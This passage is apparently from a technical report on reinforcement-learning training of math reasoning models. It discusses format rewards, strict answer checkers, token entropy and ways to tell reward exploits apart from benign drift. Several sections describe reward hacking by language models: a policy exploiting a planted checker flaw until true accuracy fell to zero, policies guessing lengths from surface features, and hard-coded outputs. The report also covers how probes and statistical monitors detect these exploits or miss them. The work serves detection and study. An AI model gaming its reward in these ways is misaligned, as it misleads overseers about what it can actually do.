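$$R_{\text{len}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \left(1 - \dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2, & 0 \le x \le p \\[8pt] 1 - 2\left(\dfrac{x-p}{1-p}\right)^2, & p < x \le 1 \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the response's length divided by the limit of 3,072 tokens, and $p$ is 0.5. The term rises from 0 for an empty response to 1 at 1,536 tokens, then falls to −1 at the limit. A badly formatted response can earn at most 0 in total.

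| Reward | Average accuracy, trained on DeepScaleR | Average accuracy, trained on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Correct answer | 53.0% | 52.1% |
| Format only | 51.6% | 50.8% |
| Format and length | 56.8% | 55.7% |

The format-and-length model's lead over the answer-trained model is less impressive than it looks, because the average gives equal weight to three benchmarks and one of them, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems. For the models trained on DeepScaleR, more than half of the lead comes from solving two more AIME problems.

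The researchers argue that the base model could already solve many of these problems but presented its answers badly. Their MATH-500 results partly support this. The base model gave a properly formatted answer 87.3 percent of the time and a correct one 61.7 percent of the time, so about 71 percent of its well-formatted answers were right. Format-only training raised the formatted share to 96.3 percent and accuracy to 70.1 percent. If 71 percent of the formatted answers had still been right, accuracy would have reached 68.1 percent, so better formatting alone can explain about three quarters of the gain. Training with a reward for correct answers raised the formatted share to 95.0 percent and accuracy to 74.0 percent. By the same calculation, formatting can explain less than half of that gain.

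In the first few dozen steps of such a run, the share of responses with boxed answers rises, repeated boxes disappear, responses get shorter and accuracy improves. These changes can occur even when the verifier accepts every well-formed answer, right or wrong, so rising benchmark scores early in training are not evidence that the verifier works.

A format reward can also ruin a model. The GSM8K experiment described above trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 problems for 100 steps with three different rewards. It tracked the share of solutions with correct answer tags separately from accuracy, which is the share of solutions whose last number was right.

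| Reward | Solutions with answer tags | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer tags only | 43.8% to 100% | 22.8% to 2.5% |
| Correct number anywhere | 39.0% to 6.2% | 25.8% to 33.5% |
| 70 percent correct number, 30 percent tags | 39.0% to 83.8% | 25.8% to 32.5% |

With the tags-only reward, accuracy had already fallen to 6 percent at step 20, and 97 percent of solutions had tags. With the second reward, the tags almost vanished, probably because the reward ignored them, while accuracy rose. A large change in tag use therefore did not always mean a collapse. The direction of the change did not separate good runs from bad ones either, since tag use also rose in the third run. These are single runs with one random seed, tested on 50 problems, so only the large differences deserve much trust.

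Model size and the larger model's math training may partly explain why a format reward helped the larger model and wrecked the smaller one. Another likely reason is that the larger model had little left to learn about format. If responses are independent and 96 percent are well formatted, about three quarters of groups of eight pass completely and so give GRPO no reward signal. When only 44 percent have tags, nearly every group is mixed, which creates strong pressure to produce tags regardless of the rest of the response. The smaller model's reward also ignored what was between the tags, so an answer without any calculation earned the full reward.

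### Adapting to a strict checker

Format also changes when a verifier rejects correct answers. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, an exact-match checker rejected 0.028672 because the reference answer was 448/15625, although the two are equal. If the policy sometimes writes fractions instead, those responses pass, and training makes fractions more common. The notation then shifts as quickly as it would if the policy had found an exploit, even though its decimal answers were also correct.

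A harmless format change may even spread faster than an exploit. Suppose the policy solves 80 percent of a set of problems, and the checker accepts fractions but never decimals. Switching from decimals to fractions raises the acceptance rate from 0 to 80 percent. For a policy that already writes fractions, an exploit that always passes raises the rate only from 80 to 100 percent. In the growth equation, the harmless change spreads four times as fast as the exploit. A sudden change of notation in a strong policy with a strict checker is therefore more likely to be adaptation than cheating.

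Such checkers are common. Chen and colleagues list pairs that text-based rules tend to treat as different, such as "alpha" and α, 1000 and 10³, or "one hundred" and 100. Math-Verify had an accuracy of 86.7 percent and an $F_1$ of 82.6 percent on the math answers in their test set. These figures, combined with the best verifiers' scores on the same answers, imply that Math-Verify rejected between 27 and 30 percent of the correct answers. This share is higher than in Huang and colleagues' tests, probably because Chen and colleagues deliberately rewrote many answers in equivalent forms.

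*Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (2025), an earlier version of the study by Huang and colleagues, reports that false negatives harm training more as the policy gets stronger. If a checker rejects every wrong answer and 10 percent of correct ones, correct answers make up 9 percent of rejections when the policy is right half the time and 47 percent when it is right 90 percent of the time. Late in a run, much of the negative signal therefore penalizes an answer's form rather than its correctness, and this alone may change format statistics.

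The same pressure can change how a policy uses boxes and tags. In the GSM8K experiment, the rule that required answer tags accepted 44 of the 140 correct solutions, so a policy could more than triple its reward by adding tags, without solving any more problems. Language can change too. When Egashira and colleagues' checker rejected English, the policy switched to Chinese.

In all these cases the training reward rises while the oracle reward stays level, which can also happen during an exploit. But a strict checker's training reward starts below the oracle reward and catches up with it, whereas an exploit pushes the training reward above the oracle reward. For the tag rule, the training reward could rise from about 9 percent towards 28 percent while true accuracy stayed at 28 percent.

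Rechecking a sample of the rejected answers takes less work. Cai and colleagues send a random fraction $q$ of them to a small judging model and estimate the number of false negatives by dividing the number of overturned rejections by $q$. Suppose a checker rejects 600 of 1,024 rollouts, and the judge rechecks 60 of the rejected answers and overturns six rejections. The estimate is 60 false negatives, and if all 424 accepted answers are correct, the checker is rejecting about 12 percent of correct answers. If this estimate falls while the notation changes, the policy is probably adapting to the checker. The estimate depends on the judge's accuracy, and the judge may also accept wrong answers.

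Adaptation does not always protect a run. Cai and colleagues also simulated a checker whose errors depended on format. It rejected 5 percent of correct answers in low-risk formats and 45 percent in high-risk ones, such as decimals or answers without a box, and it accepted 20 percent of wrong answers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3 percent on six benchmarks before training and 17.6 percent after training with this checker. Reweighting the updates to allow for false negatives raised the post-training average to 31.9 percent.

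### String checks and activation probes

Researchers can also look for an exploit in the model's internal activations. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that, in this case, predicts from those activations whether a response is honest. In the arithmetic experiment, the researcher planted an error in the checker and tested whether a probe could find the resulting exploit better than a plain check of the text.

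The checker accepted both the correct value of an expression and the value obtained by changing every minus sign to a plus. At first this flaw had no effect, because the model never produced the wrong value that way. The researcher then put the wrong value in the prompt as the result of a previous attempt, added an example that copied it and lengthened the expressions to eight terms. Within about five steps, the share of responses that copied the hint rose from 0 to 100 percent and true accuracy fell from 64 percent to 0.

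| Detector | AUC |
|---|---|
| Probe on average activations over the response | 0.998 |
| Probe on the first few tokens of the response | 0.996 |
| Size of the answer | 0.98 |
| Model's probability for its own output | 0.91 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.565 |

The AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random hacked response above a random honest one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A string check that compared the answer with the number in the prompt classified every response correctly. The probe could not improve on this, and before the model began to write, the probe could barely predict whether the response would be hacked.

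The researcher could write a string check with a perfect score because they already knew the exploit. The probe also relied on that knowledge, since it was trained on labelled examples. Neither result shows that a developer would find an unknown exploit. The general format statistics might have revealed this one, because a hacked response contained only the marker and a number. The first answer would have moved to the start of the response, whatever the planted error was.

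If the exploit's share of the batch grew from 1 to 99 percent in five steps, its log-odds rose by about 1.8 per step. At that rate, an alarm that went off at a share of 0.5 percent would have left only about three steps to react before the exploit made up half the batch.

The researcher also tried to produce an exploit that would be harder to detect from the text. The checker now required at least four lines with an equals sign, but did not test whether the steps were correct. The policy could have written false working that led to the hinted number, but it did not, apart from a brief rise to 6 percent, and true accuracy rose from 78 to 91 percent. Honest working earned the same reward and was already common, while the disguised exploit was too rare for training to reinforce. The experiment used a single small model, an artificial task and one random seed per run, so it does not show whether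 a larger model would find such an exploit.

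## Token entropy

Developers can write string checks only for exploits they already know about. They can track token entropy without that knowledge, because it is computed from the policy's token probabilities. Training code commonly logs it as a measure of how much the policy still explores. However, entropy often falls, and sometimes rises, in runs without an exploit.

### Definition and a two-token example

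At each position in a response, the policy gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If $s_t$ stands for the prompt and the text so far, the entropy at that position is

$$H(s_t) = -\sum_{v} \pi(v \mid s_t)\,\ln \pi(v \mid s_t)$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and entropy is measured in nats. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The quantity $e^{H}$ can be read as the effective number of options.

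For example, a response might have two tokens, with two possible tokens at each position. If the probabilities at the first position are 0.5 and 0.5, the entropy is 0.693 and the policy has two effective options. If the probabilities at the second are 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.325 and the policy has 1.38 effective options. The average token entropy of the response is then 0.509.

An estimate that needs less compute takes $-\ln \pi$ of only the token the policy sampled. At the second position this gives 0.105 nine times out of ten and 2.303 otherwise. The average is again 0.325, but single values are very noisy. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on small training runs, gives the full entropy calculation in two lines of code and advises logging the result from the first step.

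### How averaging and length change the number

Two definitions of a batch's entropy are in use. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, average over all tokens at once, so long responses count for more. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, average within each response first, so every response counts equally. For $G$ responses with lengths $|o_i|$, the two are

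$$H_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_t H(s_{i,t})}{\sum_i |o_i|}, \qquad H_{\text{response}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_t H(s_{i,t})$$

The choice matters when an exploit changes length. In the table, honest responses have 1,000 tokens and an average entropy of 0.40.

| Batch | Average over tokens | Average over responses |
|---|---|---|
| Honest responses only | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Half are bare answers of 10 tokens, entropy 0.05 | 0.397 | 0.225 |
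| 2 percent are gibberish of 8,000 tokens, entropy 3.0 | 0.765 | 0.452 |

Average entropy per token hardly changes even when bare answers make up half the batch, because they contain so few tokens, but it nearly doubles when 2 percent of responses are long gibberish. A team that logs only one entropy average should know whether its library averages over tokens or over responses.

Response length can also change average entropy when the policy stays the same. Suppose entropy is 0.6 over the first 100 tokens, where the policy picks an approach, and 0.2 afterwards. If every response reaches a 500-token limit, the average is 0.28. Lowering the limit to 200 tokens raises the average to 0.40.

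Yu, Li and Wu distinguish the average token entropy from the entropy of the whole response, which measures how uncertain the complete text is and equals the expected sum of the token entropies. In the example, the entropy of the whole response falls from 140 to 80 nats while the token average rises.

### Why reinforcement lowers entropy

The policy computes a score, called a logit, for every token and converts the logits into probabilities. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, related changes in entropy to a covariance. If an update changes the logit of token $v$ by a small amount $\Delta z(v)$, then

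$$\Delta H(s) \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{v \sim \pi}\big(\ln \pi(v \mid s),\ \Delta z(v)\big)$$

The result follows from the slope of the entropy with respect to one logit, which is $-\pi(v)\,(\ln \pi(v) + H)$. Multiplying each slope by $\Delta z(v)$ and adding the products gives the covariance, because the average of $\ln \pi$ is $-H$. Entropy therefore falls when an update mainly raises the logits of tokens that were already likely.

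In the two-token example, raising the likely token's logit by 0.1 increases its probability from 0.9 to 0.909 and lowers the entropy from 0.325 to 0.306. Raising the unlikely token's logit by the same amount instead increases the entropy to 0.345. A token counts as likely if its probability is above $e^{-H}$, which is 0.72 here, because above that value a small increase in its logit lowers the entropy, and below it a small increase raises the entropy. Hao and colleagues set out the four possible cases.

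| Response | Token was likely | Token was unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Rejected | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

The policy samples likely tokens far more often than unlikely ones, so most of the reinforcement in accepted responses goes to tokens that were already likely. Entropy collapsed quickly when Hao and colleagues trained only on accepted responses, but stayed high when they trained only on rejected ones.

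This argument depends on which responses the verifier accepts, not on whether they are correct, so entropy can collapse even under a perfect verifier. Verma describes an agent trained to answer questions by searching, whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The rollouts in each group became alike and earned the same reward, which left no advantage to learn from. Verma attributes the stall in learning to lost exploration.

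Researchers disagree about how well the covariance predicts actual changes in entropy. Yu, Li and Wu compared neighbouring checkpoints from 11 training runs and found that it predicted the direction of the change correctly in 42 of 44 cases. The predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.97. Hao and colleagues tested the version from Cui and colleagues during GRPO training of three models and found correlations between 0 and 0.05. Their own estimate, which also accounts for clipping and for the entropy at each position, reached about 0.4.

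The two tests probably measure different things. Yu, Li and Wu's formula takes the change in logits between two checkpoints as input, so it explains a change in entropy after it has happened. Hao and colleagues tried to predict the change from the advantages in the batch, which is much harder. The 95.5 percent figure therefore supports the mechanism, but a team could not use the formula to forecast entropy in a live run.

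### Clip-higher and entropy explosion

Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve that related benchmark performance $R$ to entropy:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

When $a$ is positive, performance rises as entropy falls and reaches its maximum of $b - a$ at zero entropy. On this view, a policy uses up entropy to gain accuracy and stops improving when none is left, so a team should keep entropy from falling too quickly.

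DAPO, a GRPO variant, already had a way to do so, called *clip-higher*. GRPO's clip removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than about 20 percent in one update. A token with probability 0.9 can't rise that much, because its probability would exceed 1, but a token at 0.01 reaches the bound at 0.012. The clip therefore mostly limits unlikely tokens in accepted responses, one of the two sources of rising entropy. Hao and colleagues confirmed that clipping fell mainly on low-probability tokens over the first ten steps of a run.

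Clip-higher raises the upper clipping bound and leaves the lower one unchanged. With an upper bound of 28 percent, a token whose probability starts at 0.01 and grows as fast as allowed reaches 0.118 after ten updates, compared with 0.062 under the usual 20 percent bound. In tests by Hao and colleagues, raising the upper bound slowed or even reversed entropy collapse, while widening the lower bound made it worse.

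Clip-higher, a remedy for entropy collapse, can also raise entropy too much. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a run that trained Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO and clip-higher. Entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80, which the paper calls an *entropy explosion*. Accuracy rose at first, then levelled off after about step 100 while entropy stayed high and volatile.

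Most of the growth in entropy came from rejected responses. Penalising a likely token spreads its probability over the alternatives, and many responses are rejected early in a run. Lowering the upper clipping bound did not solve the problem. The late plateau remained, and the model scored 32.3 percent on AIME 2024 with a bound of 20 percent, compared with 40.6 percent with a bound of 26 percent.

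Wu, Huang and colleagues instead changed how the advantage is calculated, replacing the group's mean reward with a quantile. Training then reinforces only the rare correct responses on hard problems and penalises only the remaining failures on easy ones. With this change, entropy stayed stable, accuracy kept improving, and about 80 percent of responses had an advantage of zero.

Average entropy was also high in the DAPO run while the policy's reasoning was settling into a template. The high-entropy positions held a mix of words such as "wait" and "perhaps" at step 20, but mostly "so" and "let" by step 80.

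Verma, by contrast, found that clip-higher only delayed the entropy collapse on the search agent. An explicit entropy bonus did no better, since a small bonus did not prevent the collapse, a large one produced incoherent text, and no fixed value worked for a whole run. Clip-higher can thus precede an entropy collapse in one run and an explosion in another, and neither account involves verifier error.

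### Random rewards

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepScaleR and decided each reward by a coin flip, so the reward carried no information about whether an answer was correct. This is equivalent to using a verifier that accepts half of all wrong answers and rejects half of all correct ones.

The covariance formula predicts that entropy stays constant when a coin flip decides the reward, because the reward is then unrelated to how likely the response was. In the experiment, entropy fell steadily with the usual clipping and rose without it. Clipping determined the direction of the trend even though it affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens.

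The formula misses this because it keeps only first-order terms. Random rewards push a token's logit up as often as down, so those terms cancel and smaller ones decide the outcome. For a choice between two actions with probabilities $\beta$ and $1-\beta$, the expected change in entropy without clipping is proportional to $-\Phi$, where

$$\Phi = 1 + (1 - 2\beta)\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

Entropy falls on average when $\beta$ is between 0.176 and 0.824, and rises when the choice is more lopsided. In the earlier example, with a probability of 0.9, an upward push of 0.1 lowers entropy by 0.0194 and a downward push raises it by 0.0201, for a small net increase. A language model makes many lopsided choices, which fits the rise in the unclipped runs. Clipping reverses the trend by removing some of the growth in the probability of unlikely tokens.

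Accuracy did not consistently rise or fall with entropy. On MATH-500, runs without clipping often improved as their entropy rose, while runs with clipping could get worse as theirs fell. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a stronger model, improved with clipping. Without clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and performance dropped. On a harder set of AIME problems, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with clipping fluctuated without much improvement.

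Chen, Li and colleagues conclude that entropy and performance have no deterministic causal relationship. Their experiments are enough to reject a general rule that lower entropy improves performance, but they do not isolate the causal effect of entropy, because switching off the clip also allows larger and less stable updates. The gains from random rewards are also disputed, and the paper cites other researchers who found no consistent improvement. For a team monitoring a verifier, the more useful result is that entropy fell or rose with the same useless verifier, depending on an optimizer setting.

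### Six objectives and entropy by verdict

Yu, Li and Wu compared entropy with accuracy under informative rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 8,000 math problems with six training objectives: GRPO, DAPO and four others designed to control entropy or use it to assign credit. They kept the rest of the setup the same within each model size.

The entropy curves showed no stable relation to final accuracy. The GTPO objective drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet the two models trained with it scored 61.0 and 71.0 percent on MATH-500, up from 48.6 and 36.0 percent before training. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov both limit high-covariance updates. Clip-Cov had the best average over five benchmarks for the smaller model, with one of the lowest final entropies, while KL-Cov preserved more entropy and had the best average for the larger model.

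These rankings are based on little data. Each run used one random seed, and the average gives a 30-problem AIME test the same weight as MATH-500. Clip-Cov's 3.3-point lead over GRPO on the smaller model comes mainly from solving three more problems on AIME and three more on AMC. This noise could hide a weak relation between entropy and accuracy. GTPO's large gains at near-zero entropy are harder to attribute to noise.

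One run failed outright. Under Clip-Cov, the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 accuracy fell from 60.8 percent at step 3,600 to 0.2 percent at step 4,000. Over the same period, responses grew until they hit the token limit, and the share with a boxed answer fell from 95.2 to 1.0 percent. Either response length or the boxed-answer share is enough to detect this failure without measuring entropy.

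The researchers propose splitting entropy by the verifier's decision. If the verifier accepts a share $p$ of responses, then

$$H = p\,H_{\text{accepted}} + (1-p)\,H_{\text{rejected}}$$

where the two terms are the average entropies of accepted and rejected responses. At all 12 final checkpoints that they compared, rejected responses had higher entropy. Hard problems could have caused this, since they produce both more uncertainty and more failures, so the researchers repeated the comparison within problems that had at least eight responses of each kind. The ratio stayed above one at all 12 checkpoints, and at 10 of them the confidence interval excluded equality.

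Because of this gap, average entropy can fall as the pass rate rises, even if entropy within each group stays the same. If accepted responses have an entropy of 0.2 and rejected ones 0.4, raising the pass rate from 30 to 70 percent lowers the average from 0.34 to 0.26. The drop is the same whether the policy learned more math or learned to exploit the verifier.

Yu, Li and Wu also measure how many different correct strategies survive training. They group accepted responses with valid reasoning by method and compute an effective number of strategies, $e^{H(Z)}$, where $Z$ is the strategy. Two equally common methods count as 2, and a 90 to 10 split counts as 1.38. Every trained model they could assess lost some variety, keeping 83.7 to 99.9 percent of the original number. Models that kept more also tended to solve more MATH-500 problems at least once in 64 attempts, but this comparison covers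 only five or six models per size.

A model has to judge the reasoning in each response to count strategies, but not to split entropy by verdict. That judgement could itself reveal an exploit, because it identifies accepted responses with invalid reasoning, which entropy alone does not do.

### A shortcut with entropy logged

Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, recorded entropy as a policy stopped reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on two problems with known solutions. One was to choose the largest set of activities that do not overlap in time. On this problem, rewarding the right number of activities also improved the schedules.

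The other problem was to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list. For the list 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the solution is 335, 452, 606, which has length 3. The policy had to report both the rows and the length, but the answer-only reward checked only the length, a small whole number that a policy can often guess without finding the rows.

Within a few updates, the policy stopped reasoning and gave terse answers, and response length and entropy both dropped sharply. In another run, 10 percent of the reward was for format, which required a reasoning section and valid answer fields. Length stayed close to that of the starting model, and entropy stayed higher throughout. This run also had a token limit of 7,680 instead of 2,048, so the reward was not the only difference.

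The two policies ended with similar accuracy on both the length and the rows. Both gave more consistent lengths than the starting model but remained weak at identifying the rows. To see where the lengths came from, Alam and Rastogi tried to predict each model's answers from simple features of the list, such as its range and how often neighbouring values increase. These features explained none of the variation in the starting model's answers, but they explained 74 percent under the answer-only reward and 87 percent with the format reward.

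The policy with higher entropy seems to have guessed from surface features at least as much as the terse one. Nearly all its responses contained Python code, up from 35 percent before training, but it did not work through the code to get the answer. A monitor that flags low entropy would have caught only the terse policy, although both had much the same fault.

Every rewarded length was correct, so the verifier was not accepting wrong answers. This case resembles the geometry run, where the policy earned its reward with just the number 40.

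### Does entropy lead, accompany or follow an exploit?

In Alam and Rastogi's answer-only run, entropy and length fell together, which suggests that a drop in entropy accompanies a shortcut. None of the entropy studies above compares when entropy changed with when an exploit that earns false positives began. The rest of the answer is therefore inferred from how average token entropy works.

A rare exploit adds almost no entropy. If the policy chooses between the exploit and an honest solution, that choice has an entropy of 0.031 nats when it picks the exploit 0.5 percent of the time, and 0.693 nats when it picks it 50 percent of the time. Even the larger value adds only about 0.001 nats to the average token entropy of a 600-token response.

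Average token entropy changes mainly because exploit responses have a different entropy from the responses they replace, so the change grows with the exploit's share. Suppose honest responses have an entropy of 0.40, exploit responses have 0.05, and the standard deviation between responses is 0.1. In a batch of 1,024 independent rollouts, the per-response average must then fall by 0.0094 to trigger an alarm set at three standard errors, which happens when the exploit reaches 2.7 percent of the batch. If the exploit's log-odds grow by 0.1 per step, this is about 17 steps later than a count of very short answers that triggers an alarm at 0.5 percent.

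Ordinary entropy drift makes this alarm hard to use. Verma's search agent lost an average of 0.00047 in entropy per step, and at that rate a healthy run would cross the same threshold every 20 steps.

Tracking entropy separately for accepted and rejected responses helps somewhat. If 30 percent of honest responses pass and exploiting responses always pass, an exploit used in 3 percent of the batch makes up about 9 percent of accepted responses. Its effect on their average entropy is therefore about three times as large as its effect on the batch average. But the entropy of both groups also drifts during ordinary learning.

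Entropy could also stay low or stop changing after an exploit becomes dominant, because groups in which every rollout passes no longer raise or lower it.

The best published evidence of an early sign in these studies comes from behaviour rather than entropy. In four of Verma's search-agent runs, the number of search turns per question spiked about 15 steps before the reward fell. Those runs did not involve math and failed because training was unstable, but the count directly measured what the agent was doing.

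In their survey, Gupta and Joshi recommend against treating entropy as a sign of health, and Verma advises reading it "with validation, not alone" because some low-entropy runs were improving. Entropy may be a better indicator of how likely a policy is to find an exploit than of whether it has already found one. A high-entropy policy samples unusual outputs more often, so it might find a rare exploit sooner, while a policy whose entropy has collapsed might never produce it. These studies did not test this idea. If it is correct, the fall in entropy that teams usually fear would offer mild protection against new exploits, though not against one the policy has already learned.

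## Separating exploits from benign drift

Length, box counts and entropy all change in healthy runs, so a change in a batch average is weak evidence of an exploit. Comparing accepted and rejected responses to the same problem is a better test, because most benign causes change both groups, while an exploit changes the accepted responses.

### Comparing responses to the same problem

For problem $i$, let $\bar{x}^{+}_i$ be the average of some statistic over the accepted rollouts and $\bar{x}^{-}_i$ its average over the rejected ones. The within-problem difference is

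$$D = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(\bar{x}^{+}_i - \bar{x}^{-}_i\right)$$

where the sum covers the $M$ problems in the batch that have at least one rollout of each kind.

Suppose the policy passes easy problems 80 percent of the time and hard ones 20 percent. On easy problems, accepted responses average 400 tokens and rejected ones 500. On hard problems, the averages are 1,200 and 1,300. The last column of the table adds a ten-token exploit that always passes and makes up 3 percent of the responses to every problem. Every problem counts equally.

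| Length in tokens | Half easy, half hard | 80 percent hard | Half and half, with exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch mean | 850 | 1,108 | 825 |
| Accepted responses | 560 | 800 | 528 |
| Rejected responses | 1,140 | 1,253 | 1,140 |
| Within-problem difference | −100 | −100 | −187 |

The harder batch raises mean length by 258 tokens. It also raises the averages for both accepted and rejected responses, so responses need to be matched by problem as well as split by verdict. The within-problem difference between accepted and rejected responses stays at −100 tokens. The exploit lowers the batch mean by only 25 tokens but nearly doubles the within-problem difference, and the whole change comes from accepted responses.

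The within-problem difference is also less noisy. With 128 problems, eight rollouts each, and a standard deviation of 300 tokens among responses to the same problem, the batch mean has a standard error of about 39 tokens, mostly because the mix of easy and hard problems varies by chance, so a drop of 25 tokens would go unnoticed. The within-problem difference has a standard error of about 26 tokens, so a change of 87 is more than three standard errors.

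The signal is clearest on the hard problems, where the same exploit makes up 13 percent of accepted responses, compared with less than 4 percent on the easy ones. Computing $D$ separately for problems with low and high pass rates can therefore make the exploit easier to detect. It also helps when the normal gap is wider on hard problems, because a change in difficulty would then move an overall $D$ even without an exploit.

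The length difference between accepted and rejected responses can change before mean length does. When the loss does not divide by response length, updates favour longer responses if the accepted ones are longer than the rejected ones, as the discussion of length bias showed. *Cliff* (2026), a paper on rewarding the correct opening of a failed solution, concludes that GRPO therefore prevents hacking through length. That conclusion holds only if the verifier makes no errors. Once the verifier accepts short exploits, the average length of accepted responses falls, and the updates push the whole policy towards shorter responses.

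Splitting responses by verdict can also show that a suspicious habit is not an exploit. In *X-Coder* (2026), a paper on a programming model, researchers read 700 responses and found 60 with hard-coded sample outputs or constant guesses, of which 59 failed all the hidden tests. The habit appeared in 44 percent of failing responses and 0.2 percent of passing ones, so a reward for passing those tests would discourage it. Without the split, the overall rate of 8.6 percent would have looked alarming.

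Responses should be split by the verdict on the answer, even if the reward has other parts. In Verma's book, an agent earned separate points for certain behaviours, and by step 1,302 its total reward was still rising while its accuracy fell. Splitting by total reward would have counted wrong answers with many behaviour points as successes. Verma's remedy is to reward those behaviours only when the answer is correct.

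The comparison becomes less useful as an exploit spreads. If 90 percent of responses to the hard problems above use the exploit, every rollout passes in about half of the groups of eight, and those groups drop out of $D$. The share of such groups is therefore worth logging as well.

Exploits that often fail are harder to find this way. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a Qwen3 model that learned to pick the better of two research ideas. Late in training, its responses became very long and its reward dropped. Length then fell to nine tokens and stayed there, while the reward recovered. When every response has nine tokens, accepted and rejected responses have the same length, so $D$ is zero.

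A real improvement can also change only the accepted responses. For example, they get shorter if the policy finds a shorter valid method. A change in $D$ therefore helps a team choose which responses to read, but someone still has to check whether they are correct.

### Instability that resembles an exploit

Training can also collapse when the verifier makes no mistakes. Most training code uses a fast program to write the responses and a separate one to compute the updates. The two programs round numbers differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, show that this mismatch adds a term to the training objective:

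$$\Delta J \approx \sum_{i,t} \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(X_{i,t},\ \frac{\pi_{\text{infer}}}{\pi_{\text{train}}}\right)$$

Here $X_{i,t}$ is what token $t$ of response $i$ contributes to the GRPO objective, and the fraction is the token's probability in the response-writing program divided by its probability in the training program. The policy can increase this term without solving more problems, by favouring tokens in accepted responses when the response-writing program gives those tokens a higher probability than the training program does. Dong and colleagues call this *objective-level hacking*, by analogy with reward hacking.

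They tested the idea on math problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Correcting the objective for the mismatch slowed both the mismatch's growth and the fall in entropy, and it improved validation accuracy. In another run, giving unlikely tokens 20 percent more weight was enough to make the mismatch grow. Random changes to the weights, with no consistent bias, did not have this effect.

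With stronger distortions, performance fell irreversibly and entropy behaved abnormally. Going back to an earlier checkpoint or changing the training batches did not prevent collapse. The problem was much milder in a 7-billion-parameter dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Its mismatch grew by about 2 percent, compared with 88 percent in the mixture-of-experts model over the same number of steps.

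Response length can give an early sign of this kind of failure. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on math problems and saw mean response length jump from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 near step 100. Validation accuracy collapsed roughly 200 steps later, near step 300, and the mismatch rose at about the same time as the collapse. They also prove that the error in the gradient is at most proportional to the square of response length, so tripling the length raises that limit ninefold.

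They used the length surge to decide when to lower the learning rate. Halving it every 204 steps kept the run stable, while halving it every 250 steps only delayed the collapse.

At step 100, such a surge could be mistaken for healthy growth in reasoning, but its speed is one clue. Length can triple within a few steps in these runs, whereas DeepSeek-Math-7B took 80 iterations to quadruple its response length in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. Training reward later helps distinguish instability from an exploit. It falls along with validation accuracy in the collapses that Zhang and colleagues describe, but stays high during a successful exploit.

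### Joint patterns

The table combines these signs with the evidence on length, format and entropy from earlier sections. The exploit is a bare answer that always passes. "Observed" applies only to the columns named in the last cell, because no study logged all five statistics.

| Cause | Accepted length | Distinct boxed values | Truncation | Entropy | Reward | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
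| Emerging exploit | Falls while rejected length holds | No change, or a rise if any matching box passes | Little change at first | Little change at first | Rises | Inferred |
| Longer reasoning | Rises slowly, with rejected length | No change | Low and steady | Either direction | Rises | Observed for overall length, truncation and accuracy in *SimpleRL-Zoo*; the rest inferred |
| Early format learning | Falls as repetition disappears | Settles near one | Falls | Usually falls | Rises quickly for a few dozen steps | Inferred |
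| Lower token limit | Falls at once | Falls, as more responses have no box | Jumps | Shifts at once | Falls at once | Inferred |
| Numerical instability | Probably surges, with rejected length | Unknown | Probably rises | Abnormal | Rises, then collapses | Observed for overall length and reward by Zhang and colleagues, and for entropy by Dong and colleagues; the rest inferred |

A benign change and an exploit can also act together. Suppose honest responses pass 60 percent of the time, and a lower token limit cuts off 30 percent of them, whether or not they are correct. The honest pass rate falls to 42 percent. A bare answer that always passes now has a reward advantage of 58 points instead of 40, so by the growth equation it spreads 45 percent faster. Reward can therefore drop on the day the limit changes, and a real exploit can follow soon afterwards.

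### Hacking and benign change in a Wordle log

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (2026) reports an August experiment in which a researcher tested whether logs from an old policy could show that a new one was hacking its reward. The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, played Wordle, in which a player has six guesses at a secret word. Green tiles mark letters in the right place, and yellow tiles mark letters that belong elsewhere. The game allowed only 156 words, so the researcher could calculate exactly how likely each policy was to make each guess.

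The flawed reward gave more for yellow tiles than for green ones, while the true score was higher for solving the game quickly. A policy counted as hacking if it raised the flawed reward and lowered the true score. Seven GRPO runs with flawed rewards produced no such policy. At first, collecting tiles earned only 0.03 to 0.04 more than solving the game. Adding up the reward over all turns increased this advantage to about 1.2. The policy then began to prolong its games, but it had returned to solving them quickly by the end of training. Removing the KL penalty did not produce hacking either.

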